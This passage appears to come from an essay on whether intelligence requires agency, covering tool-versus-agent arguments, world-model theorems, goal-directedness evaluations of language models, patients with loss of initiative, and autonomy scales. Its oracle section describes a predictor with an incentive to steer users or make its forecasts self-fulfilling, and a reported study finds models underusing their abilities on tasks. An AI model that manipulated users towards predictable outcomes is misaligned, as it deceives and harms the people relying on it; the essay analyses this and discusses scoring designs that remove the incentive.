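The best-known argument against a clean separation between intelligence and agency comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argues that a system that acts will outcompete one that advises and then waits for a person, and that agents will also be better at thinking. Any system with limited time has to decide which calculations to run, which facts to look up and which examples to learn from. Those decisions are actions, and a system that gets better at making them will give better answers.

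Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a cable has 1,024 segments, one of them broken, and a tester can check at any joint whether current gets through. Testing the middle of the remaining stretch each time locates the break in 10 tests. If the readings instead come from joints picked at random, with repeats, locating it takes about 1,500 readings on average, because both ends of the broken segment have to be picked.

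Gwern is right that a very good oracle would make choices of this kind. An oracle that had to consult everything it knew before answering would be too slow to be useful. But these choices all serve the answer, and the definition of an oracle excludes only goals beyond answering. Strong performance under limited time therefore takes some agency in the thin sense, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent system must want anything from the world apart from the answer.

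The argument is also about efficiency, since the person with 1,500 random readings learns exactly where the break is, just like the person with 10. Someone else can also do the choosing, as when a teacher picks the exercises or a developer picks the training data. On this evidence, agency is an instrumental requirement, and a serious one when time or data are short, but it has not yet been shown to be part of what intelligence is.

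### When an answer changes the world

Genewein and colleagues argue that an oracle, a machine that answers questions, is already an agent if its world persists from one question to the next, and that its actions are the text it produces. It has some control over events, though less than a robot has. Even if its only aim is to reduce its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the future easier to predict, or to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers.

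Suppose a forecaster announces whether a bank will fail. When it announces failure, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. When it announces survival, the bank survives 80% of the time. A forecaster that chose its announcements for accuracy would always announce failure, and would ruin a bank that would probably have survived, even though nobody gave it any aim concerning banks.

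A predictor's incentive to influence events depends on how the developer scores it. A predictor that learns from a fixed archive cannot alter the archive, so it gets no credit for influencing anything. Influence can be rewarded when the score depends on later events that the predictor's answers affect. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings creates this kind of incentive. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, which would remove the reward for influence.

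The argument also risks applying the word "agent" too broadly. If producing text in a persistent world were enough, a directory-enquiries line would be an agent too. Agency depends on whether a system selects its words because of what they will bring about. The bank forecaster does, but a predictor that simply reports the most likely continuation does not, even if its report causes a panic. So the argument gives a good reason to doubt that an oracle is harmless, but a much weaker one to think that every oracle pursues goals.

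### What a capable agent must contain

Some roboticists have thought that agents can do without predictions. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from perceiving and acting, without an explicit internal representation of the world. Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers count against the stronger versions of this idea.

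Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that makes a decision from partial information about a world in which some variables cause others. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot practise on these patients first. Richens and Everitt prove that if a system makes the best possible decision after every change of a certain kind to its world, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that bears on the outcome, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

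The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The system copes with every "local" change to any variable in the environment, meaning a change that fixes, shifts or flips the variable without reference to the others. It also copes with random mixtures of such changes.
- The system knows which change has occurred.
- The decision does not itself alter the parts of the world that determine the outcome.
- The best decision is not the same in every version of the world.
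- The world is not one of a vanishingly small set of finely balanced exceptions.

The assumption that the decision does not affect the world fits a system that labels X-rays better than one that steers a ship, and Richens and Everitt count classification as a decision task. A pure oracle whose diagnoses stayed accurate through all those changes would therefore need a causal model too. Although their title refers to agents, the requirement comes from being right under changed conditions and has little to do with pursuing a goal.

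Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with systems that do act on their surroundings. They assume a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which some series of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. It receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to n subgoals or a choice between chains, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Here δ is a failure rate, and the bound must hold for every goal of that depth. Given all this, anyone who can question the agent can recover the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

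√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, a questioner estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when the agent pushes it. The questioner sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways: press the left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press the right button and then have it open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier alternative. As k rises from 0, the agent first presses right, then switches to left when k reaches 70. The questioner can therefore estimate the probability as 0.7 without touching the door or looking inside the agent.

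The bound tightens as the chains of subgoals get longer. With n = 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of that 0.7 is off by at most 0.07, and with n = 10,001 by less than 0.01. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only what its very next action can bring about can be perfect at its job while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested a version of the recovery method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the estimates stayed low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

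*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may see only part of the state and act partly at random. For agents that act partly at random but see the whole state, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The door example shows why. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its button, then pursued that alternative as well as possible, would succeed half the time. That is at least half the best possible rate, yet the agent's choice of button would reveal nothing.

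*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea behind these results to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt object that Conant and Ashby proved merely that there is a best regulator whose response depends only on the system's state, and that such a response might be trivial. The 2026 paper extends the newer work to agents that aren't told which task they face. Such an agent can rely only on its own history, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory.

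The phrase "contains a world model" can easily suggest too much. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using the term to mean several things, from video generators to learned simulators. In the 2025 theorem, it means a set of approximate probabilities that an outsider can work out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses those probabilities to plan. A look-up table of correct actions for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not resolve Maudlin's worry about such tables.

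### Why the converse does not follow

The claim that every capable agent contains a predictive model does not imply that everything with a predictive model is an agent. Every good taxi driver knows the streets, and a street map in a sense contains the same knowledge, but the map has no goal of taking anyone anywhere. The theorems assume success at goals and derive a model from it, so they give no way to show that a system with a model has goals.

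Richens and colleagues explain the relation with three elements: a model of the world, a goal, and a rule for choosing actions. Planning uses the model and the goal to find the rule, while the 2025 theorem uses the rule and the goals to find the model. The model alone determines neither the goal nor the rule. After hearing the same forecast of rain, one person may go back for an umbrella, while another, who has just planted beans and wants the rain, goes out without one. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decisions for any objective, but someone has to supply the objective first.

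If anything, the theorems support the view that intelligence can exist without agency, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that the two come together. They identify something that a wide range of capable systems must have in common, and a predictor can have it too.

### Measuring effort separately from ability

Researchers have also tried to separate the two by experiment. A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not apply it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

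goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Suppose that choosing at random produces a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model has the ability to build one of 18 cm but builds one of 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is 2/3. Any system that does its best scores 1, whether it is clumsy or skilful.

The hard part is working out how well a model could do with the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so an accurate estimate required averaging many readings. They first tested each model on separate parts of the job, such as estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations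 of the whole job with errors of that size to predict the model's performance, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models did worse than their abilities allowed, even on these modest tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to using their full abilities. A system prompt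 telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

The models' ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks and bore little relation to their ranking by ability. This is decent evidence that goal-directedness and ability are different quantities, but it doesn't show that one can occur without the other, because the strongest models plainly had some of both. The evidence is also ageing and comes from only one toy world. Everitt and colleagues left out the "thinking" models of the time, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. A low score also doesn't always mean a lack of direction, because developers train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals quite well.

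Scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason to look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, varying the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. They also examined the model's internal activity and found a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned in text before moving, the information in its internal activity shifted from the layout of the grid towards the next move. These findings are better evidence of agency than a score alone, though the experimenters had set the goal. Arghal and colleagues caution that there is no established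 method for attributing goals to such systems.

### Agency with little intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI has separated the ability to complete tasks successfully from any need to be intelligent in doing so. On his view, ChatGPT does things with text without understanding it. Edwards, by contrast, called much the same machines "intelligence without agency". The two probably agree on the facts, and much of their disagreement would disappear under Chalmers's test, because they define the terms differently. Floridi requires little for agency but requires understanding for intelligence, whereas Edwards counts problem solving as intelligence and requires something more for agency.

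In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a preprint whose authors mostly work at one company, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) use information theory to conclude, like Floridi, that current AI has agency but not intelligence. They count a system as an agent if its internal state does not fully determine its actions, its actions affect what happens next, and predicting outcomes from causes is easier or harder than inferring causes from outcomes. To be intelligent, a system must also learn, monitor how well its learning works, and change what it observes and does when that learning stops working.

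A system can meet the preprint's conditions for agency without pursuing a goal. One example is a toy car on a circular track that moves one step forwards or backwards on the toss of a coin. It qualifies because its position does not determine the move, the move changes the position, and someone who sees only the new position cannot tell which way the car came. The conditions exclude a chess program that always plays the same move in the same internal state, even though it selects moves because they lead to winning. The preprint's experiments make a more persuasive case for monitoring. On a simulated running robot, a monitor built on these measures detected 89% of 168 disturbances, compared with 44% for a method that watched only the reward. This is a reason to build such monitors, but it doesn't establish that a system without one lacks intelligence.

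The Venus flytrap is a better example than the toy car. It closes its leaf when something touches the trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, but stays open after a single touch, which might be a raindrop. It is an agent on an undemanding definition, because it acts on its surroundings without help and gets food by doing so. It is not an agent in the stricter sense, because nothing in the plant compares the likely results of closing and staying open; natural selection favoured the mechanism for its results. The plant's intelligence is limited to counting two touches and remembering the first for about twenty seconds.

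The flytrap shows that a system can act effectively without being clever, though it does not test whether intelligence needs agency. A faster leaf would help it catch more flies without making it better at counting. Similarly, when a developer turns a chatbot into an agent, giving the language model access to a credit card lets it buy things but does not improve its reasoning.

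## Starting to act without being asked

A system can choose its actions for their results and still do nothing until somebody gives it a task. Most current AI agents work this way, and so do a few people with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement and motivation. These people are a better test than any machine of whether intelligence requires starting to act without being asked, because nobody doubts that they were intelligent before they fell ill.

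### People who wait for a prompt

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three people with brain damage from poisoning. They could move almost normally and had normal intellectual capacities, but they did hardly anything unless someone stimulated them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reviewed the condition under that name. External stimulation can completely reverse the inertia, and patients typically say that their mind is empty without it.

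*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, a neurologist's review, describes a 19-year-old in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning for a short rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another patient, a 60-year-old university professor, used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he would sit silently in front of his doctor until he was asked a question, then answer briefly and appropriately. When the doctor asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he said he had had no thoughts. His memory was intact and his intellectual level was high, but in seven years of appointments he never began the conversation.

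The most useful case for test scores is LD, a kitchen aide whom Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed for three years (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). At 26 he overdosed on heroin, his circulation collapsed, and he spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke up, he did not speak or start anything unless someone stimulated him.

| Test | What the patient does | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months | Healthy average |
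|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | Picks the piece that completes a pattern | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | Defines words, answers questions, reasons in words | 79 | 84 | 100 |
| Letter fluency | Lists words that begin with a given letter | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Card sorting | Works out the rules for sorting a pack of cards | 2 rules | 3 rules | 5 rules |

At 15 months LD scored about average on the matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns, although he had almost no drive. His verbal score was low, but he had only eight years of schooling and no earlier score to compare it with. By 36 months his ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and reported that he was dreaming again. But his matrices score had fallen by seven points, and his verbal score had risen by five. If these two tests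 partly measured the ability to start things, both scores should have risen with his drive.

LD's problems went beyond a loss of initiative, because he also did badly on tests of planning, switching and control, which psychologists call executive functions. This mixture is common. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight patients with inertia and preserved intellectual function who also behaved in some ways like people with frontal-lobe damage. A patient known as KD comes closer to a pure loss of initiative. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes him after strokes in the globus pallidus, one of the basal ganglia. His verbal and non-verbal IQ were normal, but he lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, yet after moving flat he never set up his music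 system because he "couldn't be bothered".

### Why they don't start

Schmidt and colleagues (2008) had patients with auto-activation deficit squeeze a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenter told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients could follow the instruction, but the money influenced their grip much less than it influences a healthy person's. *Choosing to Make an Effort* describes these patients as poor at converting the value of a reward into effortful action.

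Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes an extreme case. A man dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He realized he was drowning and knew a few kicks would bring him up, but he did not kick. Seeing his daughter dive in to rescue him finally roused him. Mr. M had drawn the right conclusions, so his inaction is hard to describe as a failure of reasoning.

KD's results are harder to interpret. Adam and colleagues showed him a light that turned from red to amber to green, and paid him for looking quickly at a target after the green. A glance that began just as the light turned green earned £1.50, while one that began 280 milliseconds later, about normal for someone who waits for the light, earned 9p. Looking before the green cost 10p. To make money, he therefore had to gamble on when the light would change. Healthy volunteers gambled successfully on 21% of trials and KD on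 2.2%. The volunteers learned to gamble more as the session went on, whereas KD looked early on about 8% of trials at the start and 7% at the end.

Learning is part of intelligence, so this makes it harder to claim that KD's intelligence was untouched. But perhaps he saw how to win more and did not care about a few pence. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, he glanced early on 14% of the first hundred trials and 43% of the last hundred. That suggests he had an ability he had not been using. But dopamine also affects learning, so the experiment does not show whether the drug restored his interest in the money or his ability to learn from it.

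### What the examiner supplies

All the evidence from test scores is open to a serious objection. An examiner tells the patient what to do, starts the clock and says when to go on to the next item. If the patient has lost the ability to choose, start and switch tasks unprompted, the test cannot detect the loss. A normal score would then show only that the rest of the patient's intelligence had survived.

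The card-sorting test gives this objection some support, because the examiner provides less guidance. The patient has to sort cards by colour, shape or number, but the examiner never states the rule and says only "right" or "wrong". Despite his high intelligence, the professor had not found the first rule after 50 attempts.

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) tested the objection outside the laboratory in *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man*. They gave three patients with frontal-lobe injuries a list of simple errands in a shopping area, such as buying particular items and finding out a few facts, with some rules to follow. The patients had normal or high IQs and could have done any one of the errands easily, but they left errands undone, worked inefficiently and broke the rules. They could not divide their time sensibly among several tasks when nobody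 was there to tell them what to do next.

This is good evidence that a normal IQ score can miss a serious loss of ability, so KD's normal IQ does not prove that nothing else was wrong with him. It is weaker evidence about initiation, because the experimenters supplied the errands and the patients set off to do them but could not organise them. Gottfredson's definition counts planning as part of intelligence, so by that definition the injuries reduced these patients' intelligence, even though their IQ scores did not show it.

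John Duncan and colleagues (1996) linked this kind of failure to intelligence more directly in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*. People watched letters and digits appear in two columns and read out the letters on one side. Near the end of each series a plus or minus sign told them which side to read from then on. Some people ignored the sign even though they had understood the rule and could repeat it afterwards. Duncan and colleagues called this goal neglect. They found it mainly in people with frontal-lobe damage and in healthy people with low scores on a test of general intelligence, and a spoken reminder helped. (Gemini 1.5 Pro's single measurements in the block-building tests were a similar lapse.)

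Duncan's results suggest that the ability to keep acting on a goal is among those that intelligence tests measure. But the experimenter also supplied the goal here. A person could be excellent at keeping to goals that others supply and never adopt one unprompted.

A few cases indicate that organising an action and starting it are separate abilities. Riveros and colleagues review one patient with damage to the lower part of the pallidum, who lost his drive but had no executive problems, and another with damage to the upper part, who had executive problems but no loss of self-activation. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* also distinguishes "cognitive" apathy, which comes from trouble planning and switching between tasks, from the auto-activation type. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, some people know what they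 want to do after a brain injury and often talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin.

The evidence comes from a small number of patients, and prompting does not always work even in them. Still, it favours the view that being intelligent does not in itself require starting to act without being asked. Intelligence is a capacity, so a woman who sits on a bench all day solving no problems can still have it, just as a chess champion keeps her skill while she sleeps. These cases cannot show whether someone could become intelligent without ever having acted on their own initiative, because all the patients had done so for years before they fell ill.

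### How much a system does after the request

AI developers advertise their agents as autonomous, and many of them are in the operational sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by what the user still has to do. Suppose the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for a search or a summary.
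2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
3. As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, while the agent does the research.
4. As an approver, the user mainly gives or refuses permission.
5. As an observer, the user watches.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a program that does sums in the background all day without supervision has a lot. They define the user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request, so even an agent at the fifth level is acting on a request. The same assumption is in OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which Lassiter and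 Bent quote. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* compares seven definitions of an AI agent, of which only one mentions an agent's "own agenda" and only one mentions initiating anything.

The best-known measure of operational autonomy is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

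That is an enormous increase in how much a model can do after one instruction, but METR doesn't measure what a model does without one. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) makes this point and calls what METR measures "directed" autonomy. A model could have a time horizon of a year and still never start a task without being asked.

### Taking away the triggers

Presgraves, an independent researcher, proposes a scale that rates a system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory over time, creative work and forming goals. Each dimension gets two ratings, one for when the system is working for a user and one for when it is idle. Scheduled work during idle periods scores at most a 2, and a flexible response to an outside event scores a 3. To score a 4, the system has to pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the tester removes every user prompt, scheduled trigger and outside event,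 then looks for activity that comes from the system's internal state. A program that posts a quotation every hour fails regardless of the quality of the quotations, because a schedule triggers its posts.

The average ratings for six systems were as follows.

| System | Type | Working | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | Companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 |
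| Claude Code | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | Consumer assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | Consumer assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Only Airi passed the test. The three task agents got all their idle points from schedules, such as Hermes's nightly self-improvement routine.

Presgraves acknowledges large weaknesses in the ratings. He did all the rating himself, and he is Airi's developer. He rated Airi after using it for about eleven months, but rated the other five mainly from public documents and published system prompts, with some observation of the products. Airi also runs on a timer, which he does not count as a trigger because, he argues, it only allots computing time while the content comes from Airi's internal state. He accepts that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected ratings at 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's 4s for idle behaviour, its average would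 drop from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes. It is easy to believe that task agents go quiet between tasks, even without the scale, but the finding that Airi is different depends on his contestable judgement about the timer.

Some distinction of this kind is necessary, though, if people are to pass, because a human brain never stops running and nobody can remove every prompt, such as hunger, daylight or an itch. The nearest human equivalent is more lenient. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports on people with a form of frontotemporal dementia in a room that researchers had stocked with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. Even with these things around them, they explored less on their own initiative.

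A very simple device might also pass the Idle-Gap Test. A Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped toy pet of the 1990s, beeps for food when an internal counter runs low and nobody has touched it for hours. Its beeps are predictable, so Presgraves would presumably count them as rule-following. But if the manufacturer made several counters drift at random and had their combined state determine which noise the toy made, it would be hard to say why the toy should fail, even though nobody would call it intelligent.

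Starting at the right time, however, clearly takes intelligence. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical work from an AI company, Ferreira (2026) describes a personal assistant that notices three things at once: a serious problem with a computer system at its user's workplace, a stream of messages from relatives about a school event, and that the user has been sitting still for too long. The assistant has to judge which of these deserves an interruption now and which can wait, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. The order would change if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital.

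However, it does not require initiation. A timer could send a language model the same three items every five minutes with the question "Does anything need doing?" The timer would only start the process, and the model would do all the judging. The idea that intelligence needs initiative seems to get much of its appeal from this judgement, which anyone can test by asking. Bad judgement would be a defect in the model's intelligence, but if the model judges well, it is hard to see what intelligence it would gain from working without the timer.

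### Agents with nothing to do

Researchers have used timers of roughly this kind to see what language models do without a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models in a loop with a memory store and a way to message a human operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each time a model finished a response, the software immediately ran it again with its earlier messages and notes. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

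None of the models was idle. In seven runs the model gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, arrived at an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes, and ended with a program to test it. The model could not run the program, but it found four bugs by working through it in text. In four runs the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes first. In the remaining seven runs the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. Every run of GPT-5 and o3 produced a project, every run of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

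Szeider overstates the case when he calls this behaviour unprompted. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must "proactively choose what to explore". It also mentioned cycles, memories and an operator, which may have nudged the models towards writing about their own situation. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and design more than any self-awareness. The software also started every cycle, and the models would not have run again if it had stopped calling them.

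The runs do show that a model can choose a subject when nobody has given it one. This makes it almost the opposite of the professor, who was awake all day with nothing external to stop him thinking, yet reported no thoughts. When the software calls the models with an open-ended prompt, they come up with plenty to do. The professor never acted unprompted because he lacked drive, while the models never do because nothing runs them between calls.

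### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. Players who need fewer actions score higher. Humans can solve all the games.

AI scores rose very quickly during 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best leading model 0.50% around the test's release in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation published two same-day scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its text. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

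This fits Turing's 1948 sense of initiative, because the player has to act without being told what to do. A critic who predicted in early 2026 that machines would always stop without a stated goal was wrong within months. But the machine didn't choose the goal it discovered, since the designers decided what counts as winning and the tester started the game. Discovering the goal still shows intelligence, just as a guest who works out the rules of an unfamiliar party game shows intelligence whether or not she wanted to play.

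Outside such games, agents in 2026 also formed sub-goals that nobody had set while working on assigned tasks. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes agents, which can develop further goals, from systems that only pursue the goals they started with. One of its examples is a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. Cracking things open is a new goal for the monkey, but it serves the older goal of finding food, which came from natural selection.

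## Learning by acting and having something at stake

Natural selection gave the capuchin its appetite, but the animal still has to learn by trying how hard to hit a nut. Its life fits the two strongest arguments that intelligence needs agency, which are that nothing becomes intelligent except by acting and seeing what happens, and that only a creature with something to lose can tell what matters.

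### Agency and intelligence growing up together

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper updated in July 2026, the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton, both at the University of Michigan, defend the idea that intelligence comes from acting. They divide agency into seven capacities that each come in degrees, and a fox outside a henhouse has all seven.

1. Representation: it detects features of its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it. It sees the fence, feels hungry and could dig or jump.
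2. Goal-directedness: it has a goal, a hen, and spends energy on it.
3. Expectation: it attaches a value to each available action. Digging is slow but usually works.
4. Decision-making: it picks an action on that basis and starts it.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: it carries out a series of actions over time.
6. Learning: when the result differs from what it expected, it revises the expectation.
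7. Autonomy: it does all this more or less without outside control.

A sponge larva has a little agency. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton think that agency and intelligence evolved together, starting with simple agents. An animal that acts on an expectation finds out when the expectation is wrong, so it learns by acting. What it learns lets it act in more situations, where it learns more. On their account, flexible problem solving could not have appeared without the agency to sustain it.

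This is convincing as history but weaker as a claim about what intelligence requires, partly because their list, like Lassiter and Bent's, includes abilities such as learning that most definitions of intelligence already contain. The open question is whether intelligence also requires the rest of the list, especially having goals and acting on them.

Chai and Railton's best evidence from machines is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from human games, but AlphaZero had only the rules and the results of its own games. It became stronger than AlphaGo and played entirely new moves. Chai and Railton conclude that the more freely the program acted, the more unfiltered feedback it received and the more deeply it could learn.

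Acting contributed something to AlphaZero's learning, because the program could try moves that no human had tried and find out what happened next. A program that studies only human games cannot do this. But AlphaZero's developers set the goal of winning, so the example supports the case for agency only in the undemanding sense, where the goal comes from outside.

AlphaZero also shows why practice would not be part of intelligence even if intelligence could not develop without it. Producing its network took millions of games. But engineers can copy the finished network onto another computer, and the copy plays just as well from its first move without ever having played a game.

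Chai and Railton also mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a program that people don't usually count as an agent because it takes no actions. It learned from structures that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory. Both programs are narrow, so neither shows how a general intelligence has to develop. Together they suggest that a learner needs rich evidence about what leads to what, and that its own actions are one source of that evidence.

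### What watching cannot tell

In Big Think's *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that nobody can understand causes by passive observation. Night regularly follows day, for example, but day does not cause night. To know that X causes Y, one has to prevent X and see whether Y still happens. He concludes that general intelligence "may have to be earned through the exercise of agency". He doesn't insist on a physical body, since a program that acts in a simulated world might also earn it.

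For example, a man might keep a diary of whether he used his phone in bed (X = 1) and whether he slept badly (Y = 1). Each happens on half the nights, and the two entries agree on 80% of nights. The phone may be keeping him awake, he may reach for it because he can't sleep, or stress may cause both.

We can't tell from the diary which of these explanations is right. If the phone is the cause, X is like a fair coin toss and Y matches it 80% of the time. If sleeplessness is the cause, the roles of X and Y are reversed. Either way, both are 1 on 40% of nights, both are 0 on another 40%, and each mixed combination occurs on 10%. Stress produces the same figures if it is present on half the nights and X and Y each match it, independently, about 88.7% of the time.

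Now his sister intervenes by making him use the phone on randomly chosen nights, whether or not he is sleepy. X then no longer depends on whatever normally decides it. If sleeplessness was the cause, the probability of Y returns to its usual one half.

| Explanation | Chance that Y = 1 after she sets X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after she sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The phone causes bad sleep | 0.8 | 0.5 |
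| Bad sleep causes phone use | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Stress causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To set Y to 1, she would have to ruin his sleep herself. If she makes him use the phone on 20 nights and he sleeps badly on 16, that result is about 47 times as likely if the phone is the cause as if it is not. Another thousand nights of diary entries recorded without intervening would not help her choose between the three explanations.

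Roy and Parbhoo (2026) point out in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that a doctor with records of a drug and its patients faces the same difficulty. Observation alone settles some causal questions, but Mitchell is right that in general somebody has to intervene.

However, the calculation doesn't depend on who that is. The sister could send her 20 results to a stranger. If he knew that she had picked the nights at random, he could draw the same conclusion without having met the man or touched a phone.

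### Learning from other people's experiments

Text is full of results like hers, from drug trials to failed recipes to bugs that vanished when someone changed a line of code. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data never gets beyond association. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that the experimental data in a scientific paper still come from interventions, even for a reader who did not run the experiment.

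Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner could become a competent experimenter only by studying records of someone else's experiments. An expert program was given five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. It changed each variable in turn to see what happened to the others, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. The learner trained only on recordings of the expert, and in all of them D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The learner then acted for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, used the new link and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations.

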